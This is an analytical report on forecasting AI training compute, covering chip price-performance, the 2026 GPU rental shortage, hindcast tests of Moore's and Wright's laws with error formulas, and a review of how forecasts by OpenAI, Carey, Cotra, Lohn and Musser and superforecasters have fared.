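The equipment that prints chips can expose only a limited area at once, and Nvidia's largest pieces of silicon, called dies, are close to that limit. With Blackwell, Nvidia began joining two dies in one package and selling them as a single chip. The GB200, the first Blackwell chip to sell in large numbers, is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but each die is only about 1.3 times as fast. Both chips use versions of the same manufacturing process, so transistor density had little room to improve.

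Buyers still got more computing power per dollar. A GB200 has twice the silicon of an H100, and Epoch's price data imply that it costs about 44% more than an H100 did in 2025. More of the improvement per dollar came from cheaper silicon than from faster silicon. Nvidia can make each chip faster by putting more dies in a package, but the industry's total computing power would not rise to match, because each die needs factory capacity and electricity.

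#### Seller margins

Nvidia earns a high margin, and performance per dollar would improve if competition forced it to cut prices. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay manufacturers less than Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia. At the price Google pays, its TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300, according to Epoch AI. An outside buyer would pay more than Google does, so the TPU's technical advantage is smaller than that.

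A factor of 2.5 is worth about two and a half years of progress at 1.43× a year. A developer that gets it through a price cut or a change of supplier cannot get it again. The cost of a whole data centre would also fall by less. If chips make up half of that cost, halving their price lowers the total by only a quarter.

### Moore's law was a series of one-time gains

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at their past rates, because so many of the gains came from short-term solutions. But earlier gains in computing often came from temporary improvements too. In the 1990s, shrinking transistors made them switch faster without using more power per unit of area. When that stopped in the mid-2000s, manufacturers put several processors on each chip. Graphics chips used many more, and designers then added 16-bit arithmetic and tensor cores. None of these improvements could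 have sustained progress alone, but performance kept rising because another one usually followed.

A forecaster who counted only known improvements would therefore have predicted a slowdown far too often. Statistical forecasts avoid this error by extrapolating the overall rate of progress instead of its individual causes.

The argument is a good reason to expect further progress, but not necessarily at the same rate. Improvement in ordinary processors did slow down, and the long-run trend looks smoother if one follows whichever kind of chip is improving fastest. Chip sales also fund most of the research behind new improvements, so the next one might take longer if spending on AI chips levelled off.

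A reasonable central assumption is that performance per dollar grows about 1.4× a year. A more cautious assumption is 1.3×, in case few new one-time gains appear. Over five years, these rates give increases of 5.4× and 3.7×, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about spending.

### How computing became more expensive in 2026

Computing can become more expensive in the short run even as chips improve. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, May 2026) estimated that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. Cloud companies cannot quickly add chips when demand rises, so customers bid up the price of the chips already running.

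The H100 is an example, because the chip itself did not change. The price of a one-year rental contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Many observers had expected the price to fall once Blackwell chips offered cheaper computation. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase mainly to demand for AI agents, image and video generation, and open models. Higher costs also contributed. Contract prices for some kinds of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud operators then delayed or cancelled new installations, which made the shortage worse.

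Rental prices kept rising into the autumn. By late October, they had risen since January by 160% for the H200 (an H100 with more memory), 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. These figures and the earlier ones don't form a single series. S&P Global Energy, which recently began publishing daily GPU rental prices, notes that prices vary with the provider, the type of service and the contract.

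List prices from one company allow a cleaner comparison. On 1 October the cloud provider Nebius raised its hourly price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 and for a B300 from $7.85 to $9.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The B300 is about 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. A customer who moved from an H100 in September to a B300 in October would have got only about 2% more peak FLOP per dollar, because the price increase cancelled almost all the benefit of a chip released three years later.

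The shortage may have begun to ease for some customers. Contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, according to a SemiAnalysis post quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Elon Musk replied that prices were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips but still rising significantly for large blocks with fast networking, which large training runs need.

Epoch's price-performance series ends in 2025 and uses purchase prices, so it doesn't include any of this. For a developer that rents its chips, a 30% price increase would reduce a year's gain in FLOP per dollar from 1.43× to 1.10×. Companies that already own their chips are less affected. Growth in AI spending partly caused the increase, so a forecast that multiplies rising budgets by the usual improvement in FLOP per dollar will overestimate compute during a shortage.

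## Which methods of extrapolation have been tested on past technologies?

Researchers have tested two simple rules on dozens of past technologies. Under the generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two rules have forecast costs about equally well. The tests support extrapolating the price-performance of AI chips, though with wider error ranges than a smooth trend line suggests. They give much less support for extrapolating spending, which accounts for most of the growth in training compute.

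### How a hindcast works

A hindcast is a forecast of a period that has already passed. The forecaster picks a past date, say 1985, fits a rule to the data from before then, forecasts the following years and compares the forecasts with what happened. Repeating this from every possible starting date gives many forecast errors for one technology, and pooling dozens of technologies gives thousands.

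Testing a method's predictions separately from its fit matters because a rule with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any historical curve, including its chance variations, and then fail to predict the next few years.

Hindcasts have weaknesses too. Forecasts made in 1985 and 1986 cover mostly the same years, so a thousand forecast errors provide much less information than a thousand independent tests. Researchers also choose which technologies to include already knowing which ones succeeded.

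### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran the first large comparison. They collected the unit cost and annual production of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. The records covered 10 to 39 years, with costs adjusted for inflation. The six rules differ in what they use to predict cost:

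| Rule | What cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Generalised Moore's law | Time |
| Wright's law | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright's law | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | This year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's production and earlier cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

Hindcasting matters because a rule can fit past data well and still forecast poorly. The Nordhaus rule did this, and its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. That comparison used 37,745 forecast errors from the other five rules.

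Wright's law was slightly more accurate than Moore's. Its errors grew a little more slowly with the length of the forecast, though the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. Goddard's rule did worse over short periods, and the rule of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse over long ones. For all five rules, the fitted results imply a typical error of about 20% after four years and about 55% after ten. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. The choice between Moore's and Wright's laws therefore matters little for a forecast that assumes past conditions will continue.

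### Why Moore's and Wright's laws look alike

The two laws can be written as:

Moore: cost = *B* × e^(−*mt*)

Wright: cost = *B* × (cumulative production)^(−*w*)

Here *t* is time in years, *B* sets the starting level, and *m* and *w* set how fast cost falls. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, cost also falls exponentially under Wright's law, with *m* = *w* × *g*. Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Nagy and colleagues found that the relationship held closely across their data, because production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially.

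*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) covers 51 technologies, most of them from the same database. For transistors, cumulative production grew about 1.79× a year and cost fell about 39% a year. Cumulative production doubled every 1.2 years, and each doubling cut the cost by 44%. As long as production kept growing at that pace, a forecaster could have used either the 39% yearly decline or the 44% decline per doubling and reached the same answer.

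Researchers can tell the laws apart only when production departs from its trend. Most departures are hard to see in cumulative production, because good and bad years in a growing industry largely average out in the running total. For DRAM, a type of computer memory, growth in cumulative production varied only about half as much from year to year as growth in annual production.

In their hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues also gave Wright's law the actual production figures for the years being forecast, whereas a real forecaster would have to forecast production before forecasting cost. Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law.

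### How far wrong can a trend go?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a Moore's law forecast should be. They began with a model of how cost changes from one year to the next:

change in log cost = *μ* + random shock

The drift, *μ*, is the average yearly change, which is negative when cost falls. The shocks have a standard deviation of *K*, which is larger for technologies with more erratic progress. In this model, a random walk with drift, the effect of a bad year is permanent because the next year's progress starts from the new level. With an ordinary trend line, a bad year is a temporary departure and cost soon returns to the line.

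The forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average change over the past *m* years. Only the first and last costs in that period affect the average, because the changes add up to the difference between those two costs.

If the shocks are independent, the variance of the error in log cost, *τ* years ahead, is:

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term, *τ*, comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which is the average of *m* past changes. This error grows with every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. Beyond that, error in the estimated drift matters more than future shocks.

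A short record also makes *K* hard to estimate. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by multiplying the expected squared error, measured relative to the estimated *K*, by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), where *m* is the number of yearly changes in the record. The factor is 2 for five changes, and the correction doesn't work for three or fewer.

#### The correlation term

Actual squared errors turned out to be about twice as large as this formula implies. One reason is that good years tend to follow good years, and bad years follow bad ones. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next:

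random shock = *v*(this year) + *θ* × *v*(last year)

Here *v* is the new, independent part of the shock. When *θ* is positive, successive shocks reinforce each other and forecasts drift further off course. The variance becomes:

*K*²/(1 + *θ*²) × [−2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)]

Farmer and Lafond chose *θ* = 0.63 because it best matched the observed errors. For long records and long forecasts, this value makes the variance about 1.9 times what it would be without correlation.

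Direct estimates of *θ* from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. Each technology's record is too short to estimate *θ* well, but the gap may also mean that the value of 0.63 compensates for something missing from the model, such as changes in the underlying trend.

#### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data (five yearly changes). They then divided each error by the estimated *K* for that technology to put steady and erratic technologies on the same scale.

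With *θ* at 0.63, the errors grew with the length of the forecast almost exactly as the formula implies, and their spread matched the expected distribution. The errors also shrank when Farmer and Lafond used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, as they should if trends are fairly stable. In forecasts of more than 11 years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than expected.

Farmer and Lafond's test is strong evidence that a simple method can estimate the uncertainty of its own forecasts, but the choice of technologies favors the method. They selected the 53 technologies using complete records, including the years they then forecast. A forecaster at the time could not have known to exclude the other 13, which include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The test therefore probably understates the risk that progress will stall. Most of the 53 are chemicals, and only four are hardware: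 transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes.

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025), a chapter for a Santa Fe Institute volume on the economy as a complex system, brings together a decade of work on such models at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking.

### A four-year forecast for AI chips

Suppose a forecaster has six yearly observations of AI chip price-performance and wants to know how much it will improve over the next four years. The calculation needs these inputs:

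- **Trend:** 1.4× a year, the central assumption from the previous section. Its natural logarithm is 0.336.
- **Length of record:** six observations, so *m* = 5. This is an assumption for the example. Epoch AI's quarterly series covers less than three years, too short for the method.
- **Size of the shocks:** *K* = 0.28. Five changes are too few to measure this well, so the value comes from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that faster progress is usually less steady, with *K* roughly equal to 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement in logarithms. For comparison, *K* was 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM.
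- **Correlation:** either none or *θ* = 0.63.
- **Shape of the errors:** a normal distribution in logarithms, treating *K* as known. A 90% range then extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the central forecast.

The central forecast is 1.4⁴ (3.8) times today's price-performance. Without correlation, the standard deviation is 0.28 × √(4 + 16/5) = 0.75. The 90% range therefore runs from the central forecast divided by e^(1.645 × 0.75), or about 3.4, to the central forecast multiplied by the same factor. With correlation, the standard deviation is 0.95 and the factor is 4.8.

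| Years ahead | Central forecast | 90% range, no correlation | 90% range, *θ* = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4× | 0.85–2.3× | 0.85–2.3× |
| 2 | 2.0× | 0.91–4.2× | 0.79–4.9× |
| 3 | 2.7× | 1.0–7.5× | 0.79–9.6× |
| 4 | 3.8× | 1.1–13× | 0.81–18× |

With correlation, the top of the range is 2.7 times the bottom after one year and 23 times after four. The range includes a small fall in price-performance over the whole period.

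The size of the shocks affects the result most. Halving *K* from 0.28 to 0.14 would narrow the four-year range with correlation to between 1.8× and 8.4×. Lengthening the record from five yearly changes to 30 would narrow it less, to between 1.1× and 14×, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from shocks that haven't happened yet.

The range with correlation is probably too wide for AI chips. Their price-performance rises in steps as new chip generations arrive, so a bad year is often followed by a good one. Hard disks, for which Farmer and Lafond estimated a slightly negative *θ*, may be a better guide than the average technology. But a long shortage could keep prices above trend for several years, which would widen the range.

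Even the narrower range is much wider than the gap between the two growth rates suggested in the previous section, 1.3× and 1.4× a year, which compound to 2.9× and 3.8× over four years. Those rates are reasonable estimates of the long-run trend, but progress over any particular four years could easily fall below 2.9× or above 3.8×.

### Why spending is harder to extrapolate

These tests all measure the cost or performance of a product, not how much a company or industry invests. They therefore give less support for extrapolating a steady rise in budgets than a steady fall in costs.

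Extrapolating spending calls for caution, partly because managers at a handful of companies set the budgets for the largest training runs and can cut them within months. They watch the same customers, investors and competitors, so they may all cut at once. There is only one AI industry, with only a few years of rapid growth, so forecasters can't average over dozens of similar cases.

Spending also has a ceiling. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at about $500 million. If that cost grew 3.5× a year, it would pass $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output, in less than ten years. Price-performance growing 1.4× a year would improve about 29-fold in ten years, while transistor costs once fell by that factor in about seven.

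Farmer and Lafond's error formula would also be misleading for spending, because it treats outcomes above and below the trend as equally likely. As spending approaches a ceiling, outcomes above the trend become impossible.

#### What happened to growth in quantities

The closest tests concern how widely people use or produce a technology. Farmer and Lafond reported from early work that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. They gave the example of nuclear power, for which a 1980 forecast based on production alone would have been far too optimistic.

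They also used solar energy as an example. Solar had grown 42.5% a year for three decades and supplied about 0.22% of the world's primary energy (energy before conversion into electricity and fuels). Extending the trends in solar and total energy use gave solar a 20% share in 2027. On that path, it should have reached about 6% by 2024.

The actual figure was probably less than half of that. Solar supplied about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to data in *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026). Electricity generation uses about 40% of primary energy, so solar's share of all energy was around 2.5%. Farmer and Lafond presented the extrapolation only as a rough guide, without an error range. Solar still grew enormously, but extrapolating a steady 30-year trend overestimated its share by a factor of more than two within a decade.

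A newer study, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), used 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, to test forecasts that allow for such a slowdown. The technologies' growth followed S-curves, which rise almost exponentially at first and then level off. Forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual level were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even decades ahead.

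That result is better than one might expect, but it is hard to apply to AI spending. The study included only technologies that had already reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling, so it left out those that failed early. A forecaster also can't know at the time that a technology is at 5% of its ceiling. Solar's growth so far, for example, is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, and Wagenvoort's estimate puts solar anywhere from 0.3% to 14% of its eventual level.

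*Sigmoids behaving badly* explains why S-curve forecasts tend to be poor until the data include the point where growth begins to slow. Data from the growth phase contain little information about what will later slow it. Smooth exponential growth in AI spending is therefore compatible with a ceiling two years away or ten. Estimating that ceiling requires looking at revenues and sources of finance.

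### How slower spending could make chips improve more slowly

Forecasts of training compute usually treat spending and price-performance as separate factors. Under Wright's law they are linked, because lower spending means fewer new chips, so cumulative production grows more slowly and costs fall more slowly. Under the generalised Moore's law, chips improve at the same rate regardless of spending.

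Recent growth rates give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose production is measured in computing power, so that unit cost is the price of one FLOP/s. The computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5× a year, and price-performance about 1.4×. If cumulative production has grown as fast as sales, then:

*w* = log 1.4 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 0.37

Each doubling of cumulative production would then cut cost by 22%, close to the 23% that Lafond and colleagues found for solar panels.

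These rates also imply that spending on AI chips has grown 2.5 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.79× a year. Under Wright's law, spending has a double effect: it buys more chips, and the extra production makes later chips cheaper, so the same money buys still more. With steady growth:

log growth of price-performance = *w*/(1 − *w*) × log growth of spending

The multiplier is 0.58, so if spending growth fell from 1.79× to 1.3× a year and stayed there, price-performance growth would eventually fall from 1.4× to about 1.16× a year.

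If spending stopped growing altogether, chips would still improve for a while, because companies would keep buying them and cumulative production would keep rising. Yearly production is spending divided by unit cost, so with constant spending it grows in proportion to cumulative production to the power *w*. Solving for cumulative production and then for cost gives:

improvement in price-performance after *t* years = (1 + 0.58*t*)^0.58

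The 0.58 inside the brackets is the earlier growth rate of spending in natural logarithms. It equals the multiplier only by coincidence.

| Years after spending levels off | Moore's law | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| 2 | 2.0× | 1.6× |
| 3 | 2.7× | 1.8× |
| 5 | 5.4× | 2.2× |

If spending levelled off across the industry, the yearly improvement in price-performance under Wright's law would fall from 30% in the first year to 10% in the fifth. If budgets for training runs levelled off too, training compute would only about double in five years, whereas it would rise 5.4-fold if price-performance kept growing 1.4× a year. A single developer that froze its budget while other companies kept buying chips would still benefit from the resulting improvements.

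Both laws work in the hindcasts while production grows exponentially, and annual production rarely fell much in the data that Nagy and colleagues used, so the hindcasts can't settle which law is right. Lafond and colleagues stress that the link between cumulative production and cost is well established but that its cause is not. Production may lower costs through experience, but lower costs also increase demand, and therefore production, which would create the same pattern. Another possibility is that companies that expect to sell more spend more on research. Some technologies have also improved a lot with little growth in production, which counts against a strict form of Wright's law.

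Chips may improve partly with time and partly with production. The Nordhaus rule combines both effects, and it forecast so badly because short records make them hard to separate.

For AI chips, the calculation above probably overstates the slowdown. It counts only AI chips as experience, although phone and computer chips use many of the same factories and manufacturing methods. Improvements already in development would also keep arriving for some years after spending stopped growing. But AI chip sales pay for research, so some slowdown seems likely.

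In the short run, more spending can raise the price of computing, as it did in the 2026 shortage, because factories need time to expand. Over several years, the fall in cost that Wright's law predicts as cumulative production grows is likely to matter more. A low forecast for spending should therefore usually go with a lower forecast for price-performance. Treating the two as independent makes the forecast range for training compute too narrow, especially at the low end.

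## How have past forecasts of training compute fared?

Forecasts made before 2023 missed in both directions. Extending the trend that OpenAI published in 2018 predicts that the largest training run of 2026 would use thousands of times more compute than it actually did. In 2022, by contrast, skilled forecasters expected the most expensive run of 2050 to cost less than xAI spent on Grok 4 in 2025. The most accurate forecast, made in 2020, was close to the actual compute of the largest run of 2025, partly because two errors cancelled out.

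Several of these forecasts measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling (2018)

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated the compute behind 15 well-known results. In the trend fitted to them, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5× a year. It rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

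OpenAI thought the growth in training compute could last "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough, but gave no figure for a future year. The hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing hardware. Companies also used most of their AI chips to run finished models and could switch some to training. OpenAI warned that cost would eventually limit growth, but said past trends could not show when.

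The early runs were small enough to scale up cheaply. AlexNet took under a week to train on two GPUs. Until 2014, most runs used one to eight GPUs, and the large runs of the next two years used 10 to 100. Repeating such increases a few times raises the cost from millions of dollars to billions and then trillions.

Growth slowed almost immediately. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-3, about 31 months later, used 3,640. Compute doubled once in that time, while the trend implied nine doublings. By early 2021, a post titled *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* argued that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it.

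The table extends the 3.4-month doubling to later models. The fitted trend starts from 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day of GPT-3's release. That value for OpenAI's line comes from *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The last column starts from AlphaGo Zero instead.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Fitted trend | Trend too high by | Too high by, starting from AlphaGo Zero |
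|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.5× | 290× |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 90× | 4,600× |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^29 | 1,100× | 55,000× |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 10^27 | 9 × 10^30 | 9,000× | 480,000× |

The fitted trend reaches Astra's compute in December 2022, almost four years too early. With the same growth rate, a forecast that started from the record model, AlphaGo Zero, would be about 50 times higher in every later year than one that started from the trend line, because AlphaGo Zero was far above the line.

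Extending the older two-year doubling from AlphaGo Zero would also have failed. It gives about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by September 2026, nearly 300 times too low. Actual growth from AlphaGo Zero to Astra was about 2.7× a year, which falls between the two historical rates. OpenAI's record covered only about five years, and a forecast for 2026 had to extend it by nearly nine.

### Carey's spending limits (2018)

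Two months after OpenAI published its analysis, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, asked how long anyone could afford the trend. The calculation needs a starting cost, a growth rate for cost and a ceiling:

years remaining = log₁₀ (ceiling ÷ starting cost) × years for cost to rise tenfold

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation had fallen tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Carey's footnotes contain a small algebraic slip, which makes these times 7 to 9% too long.)

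Carey set a spending ceiling of $20 billion for private companies, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The ceiling for the US government was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, similar to peak spending on the Manhattan Project. The trend would reach the first ceiling in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the second in 5 to 6. Specialised chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

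These were upper limits, and they held. Carey also quoted Greg Brockman, who had told a congressional committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware. Carey called this bold because private companies would be unable to keep up by then. Five years of doubling every 3.4 months is a 200,000-fold increase. GPT-4, released near the end of that period, used about 125 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

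Carey's limits were much less useful for predicting what companies would spend. If the 2018 trend had continued, the $20 billion run would have come around early 2022 and used about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Astra used roughly that much in 2026, but at Grok 4's cost per FLOP, its training run would have cost about $1 billion. The cost is lower because chips had improved and Carey's starting cost covered more than the final run. The trend ended long before any company approached the ceiling.

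### Cotra's separate curves (2020)

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train an AI that would transform the economy. Unlike OpenAI, Cotra forecast spending and FLOP per dollar separately. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out both forecasts and quotes much of the reasoning.

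Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, with a conservative estimate of $300 million. To reach $1 billion, spending would have to double about every six months, a rate she thought consistent with recent growth and with the resources of companies such as Google.

For later years, Cotra based her forecast on how much a company might be able to raise. The biggest technology companies were worth close to $1 trillion and might borrow 10 to 50% of that for a promising enough project. The final training run would take only part of the money, so she settled on $100 billion for a run in 2040. Reaching that from $1 billion in 2025 implied that spending would double about every two years. In her forecast, spending would eventually reach 1% of the largest economy's GDP and then grow only as fast as that economy.

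In her 2020 model, Cotra projected that one dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, with the price of computation halving every two and a half years. At her projected spending of $1 billion, the largest training run would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It cost about $500 million, half of her figure, but each dollar bought about 2.5 times as much computation as she had expected.

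The forecast looked much less accurate in earlier years. Cotra thought it quite likely that a developer would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost about $2 million. Her figures included unpublished models, which she thought were already larger than the public ones, but no run that large is known from those years. After technology shares fell in 2022, she said a $1 billion run by 2025 seemed less likely. Spending then rose quickly enough to make her original forecast look good.

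In the same update, Cotra raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar to 3.8 × 10^18 because Nvidia's A100 was two to three times better value than her reference chip, large companies paid two to three times less than the public rental price, and utilisation had improved from about a third to a half. Judging by Grok 4's cost, the new figure was almost four times too high. Hadshar found it already too low compared with a 2023 estimate from Epoch AI, but that estimate was probably of a chip's peak performance per dollar rather than the performance per dollar of a whole training run.

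Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) also judges that Cotra's forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar were fairly close. Her large error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. That error made her date for transformative AI too late but doesn't affect her forecast of physical compute.

Cotra's curves imply much slower growth after 2025, about 1.9× a year. Starting from 4 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, they give about 8 × 10^26 by September 2026, close to the estimate for Astra. Because that estimate is so uncertain, the match is only weak evidence that growth has slowed to Cotra's rate.

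### Lohn and Musser's comparison with US GDP (2022)

In January 2022 Lohn and Musser carried OpenAI's trend forward to show that it could not last. They priced computation at about $450 per petaflop/s-day, based on renting Google's AI chips at their advertised peak speed. At first they held that price constant. A run on the trend would then cost:

| Comparison | Cost | When the trend reaches it |
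|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | — | June 2026 |

Cheaper compute would only slightly delay the point at which the cost of following the trend exceeds US GDP. That point would come in November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

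They found a similar limit in the supply of chips. Data centres were receiving perhaps 35 million AI chips a year, a deliberately generous estimate. By the end of 2025, a single training run on the trend would need all of those chips for three years. Because compute on the trend doubles every 3.4 months, even a tenfold error in the supply estimate would move that date by only a year.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have done so. They were right that it could not last, but growth had already fallen below the trend when they wrote. By their own figures, GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted. They also calculated that a trillion-parameter model Nvidia had described would have been a year behind the trend if Nvidia had released it in October 2021.

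They expected compute to keep growing more slowly after the break, but gave no growth rate. They thought progress would depend more on better algorithms, and suggested that OpenAI had turned from training a bigger model to adapting GPT-3 for products. Fourteen months later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was trained with about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3.

Lohn and Musser did better when they estimated the cost of particular models. They calculated that a hypothetical GPT-4 with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and cost about $200 million. The real GPT-4 used about half as much compute. They also estimated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would occupy 83,000 chips for a year and cost over $2 billion, which they considered within a nation-state's means. At the chip speed they assumed, that is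 about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Three and a half years later, xAI used slightly more compute to train Grok 4, at about a quarter of the estimated cost.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (2022)

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast in teams and exchanged written arguments. One question was how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, and another was about the price of computation. Around 30 superforecasters answered each.

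The median superforecaster expected the largest experiment by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, with a 90% range of about $10 million to $70 million. Hadshar calculated that the superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 and 2050 implied that spending would double every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050.

| | Cotra (2020), for 2025 | Superforecasters (2022), for end of 2024 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
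|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of largest run | $1 billion | $35 million | $500 million |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^17 | 10^18 |
| Implied training compute | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Later doubling time of spending | 2 years | 8.4 years | — |

The costs are in dollars from different years, but adjusting for inflation would change them by less than a fifth. The superforecasters' implied compute combines the medians from two questions, so it isn't a forecast that any of them made.

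GPT-4, which cost about $40 million to train, passed the median forecast in March 2023, less than five months after the tournament closed. Grok 4 came seven months after the forecast date of end-2024, so the table somewhat overstates the error. If costs were growing 3.5× a year, the equivalent cost at the end of 2024 would be about $240 million, still seven times the median.

The teams' reasons explain why the forecasts were so low. Some forecasters believed that the cost of the largest runs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, and they applied a modest multiplier to that figure. Those with higher forecasts looked at company budgets and past megaprojects instead. The low forecasters also pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, and to a shortage of training text, which they expected to keep models small. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset any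 increase in model size.

One team cited Carey's post, noting that OpenAI's trend would bring the cost to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies could pay. That was a good argument against tenfold annual growth, but not against slower growth. Starting from the forecasters' own $10 million, growth of 2.4× a year (the rate Cottier and colleagues later measured for the period since 2016) gives about $67 million by the end of 2024. That is almost double the median, and any large company could have afforded it.

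Poor data also affected price forecasts. Many participants on one team relied on an outdated Wikipedia table, and some predicted future prices higher than those already available. Discussion didn't reliably correct such errors. The experts' initial spending forecasts were well above the superforecasters', but the experts later lowered them.

The organisers later scored 38 of the tournament's questions on AI, climate technology, weapons and other subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Individual forecasters did no better overall than a rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat that rule.

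The superforecasters' 90% range for 2024 stopped at $70 million. The timing was unlucky, since the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and investment in AI surged, but a 90% range should allow for surprises.

### Which error has been more common?

Forecasters have underestimated spending slightly more often than they have extrapolated a rate that could not last. The tournament's superforecasters underestimated it badly, and Lohn and Musser did so more mildly when they expected developers to turn away from ever-larger runs. Brockman's five-year forecast is the clearest example of extrapolating an unsustainable rate, because OpenAI's published analysis was more guarded and Carey, like Lohn and Musser, extended the trend only to show that it would fail. Cotra's spending forecast for 2025 was about double the actual figure, a small error by comparison.

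The superforecasters' estimates were too low because they assumed that budgets would stay near their recent level. None of the low forecasts came from a calculated spending ceiling that developers later exceeded. Carey's ceiling of $20 billion and Cotra's of 1% of GDP are still well above the estimated cost of any known training run. A ceiling limits how long spending can grow, but it gives little information about how fast spending will rise before then.

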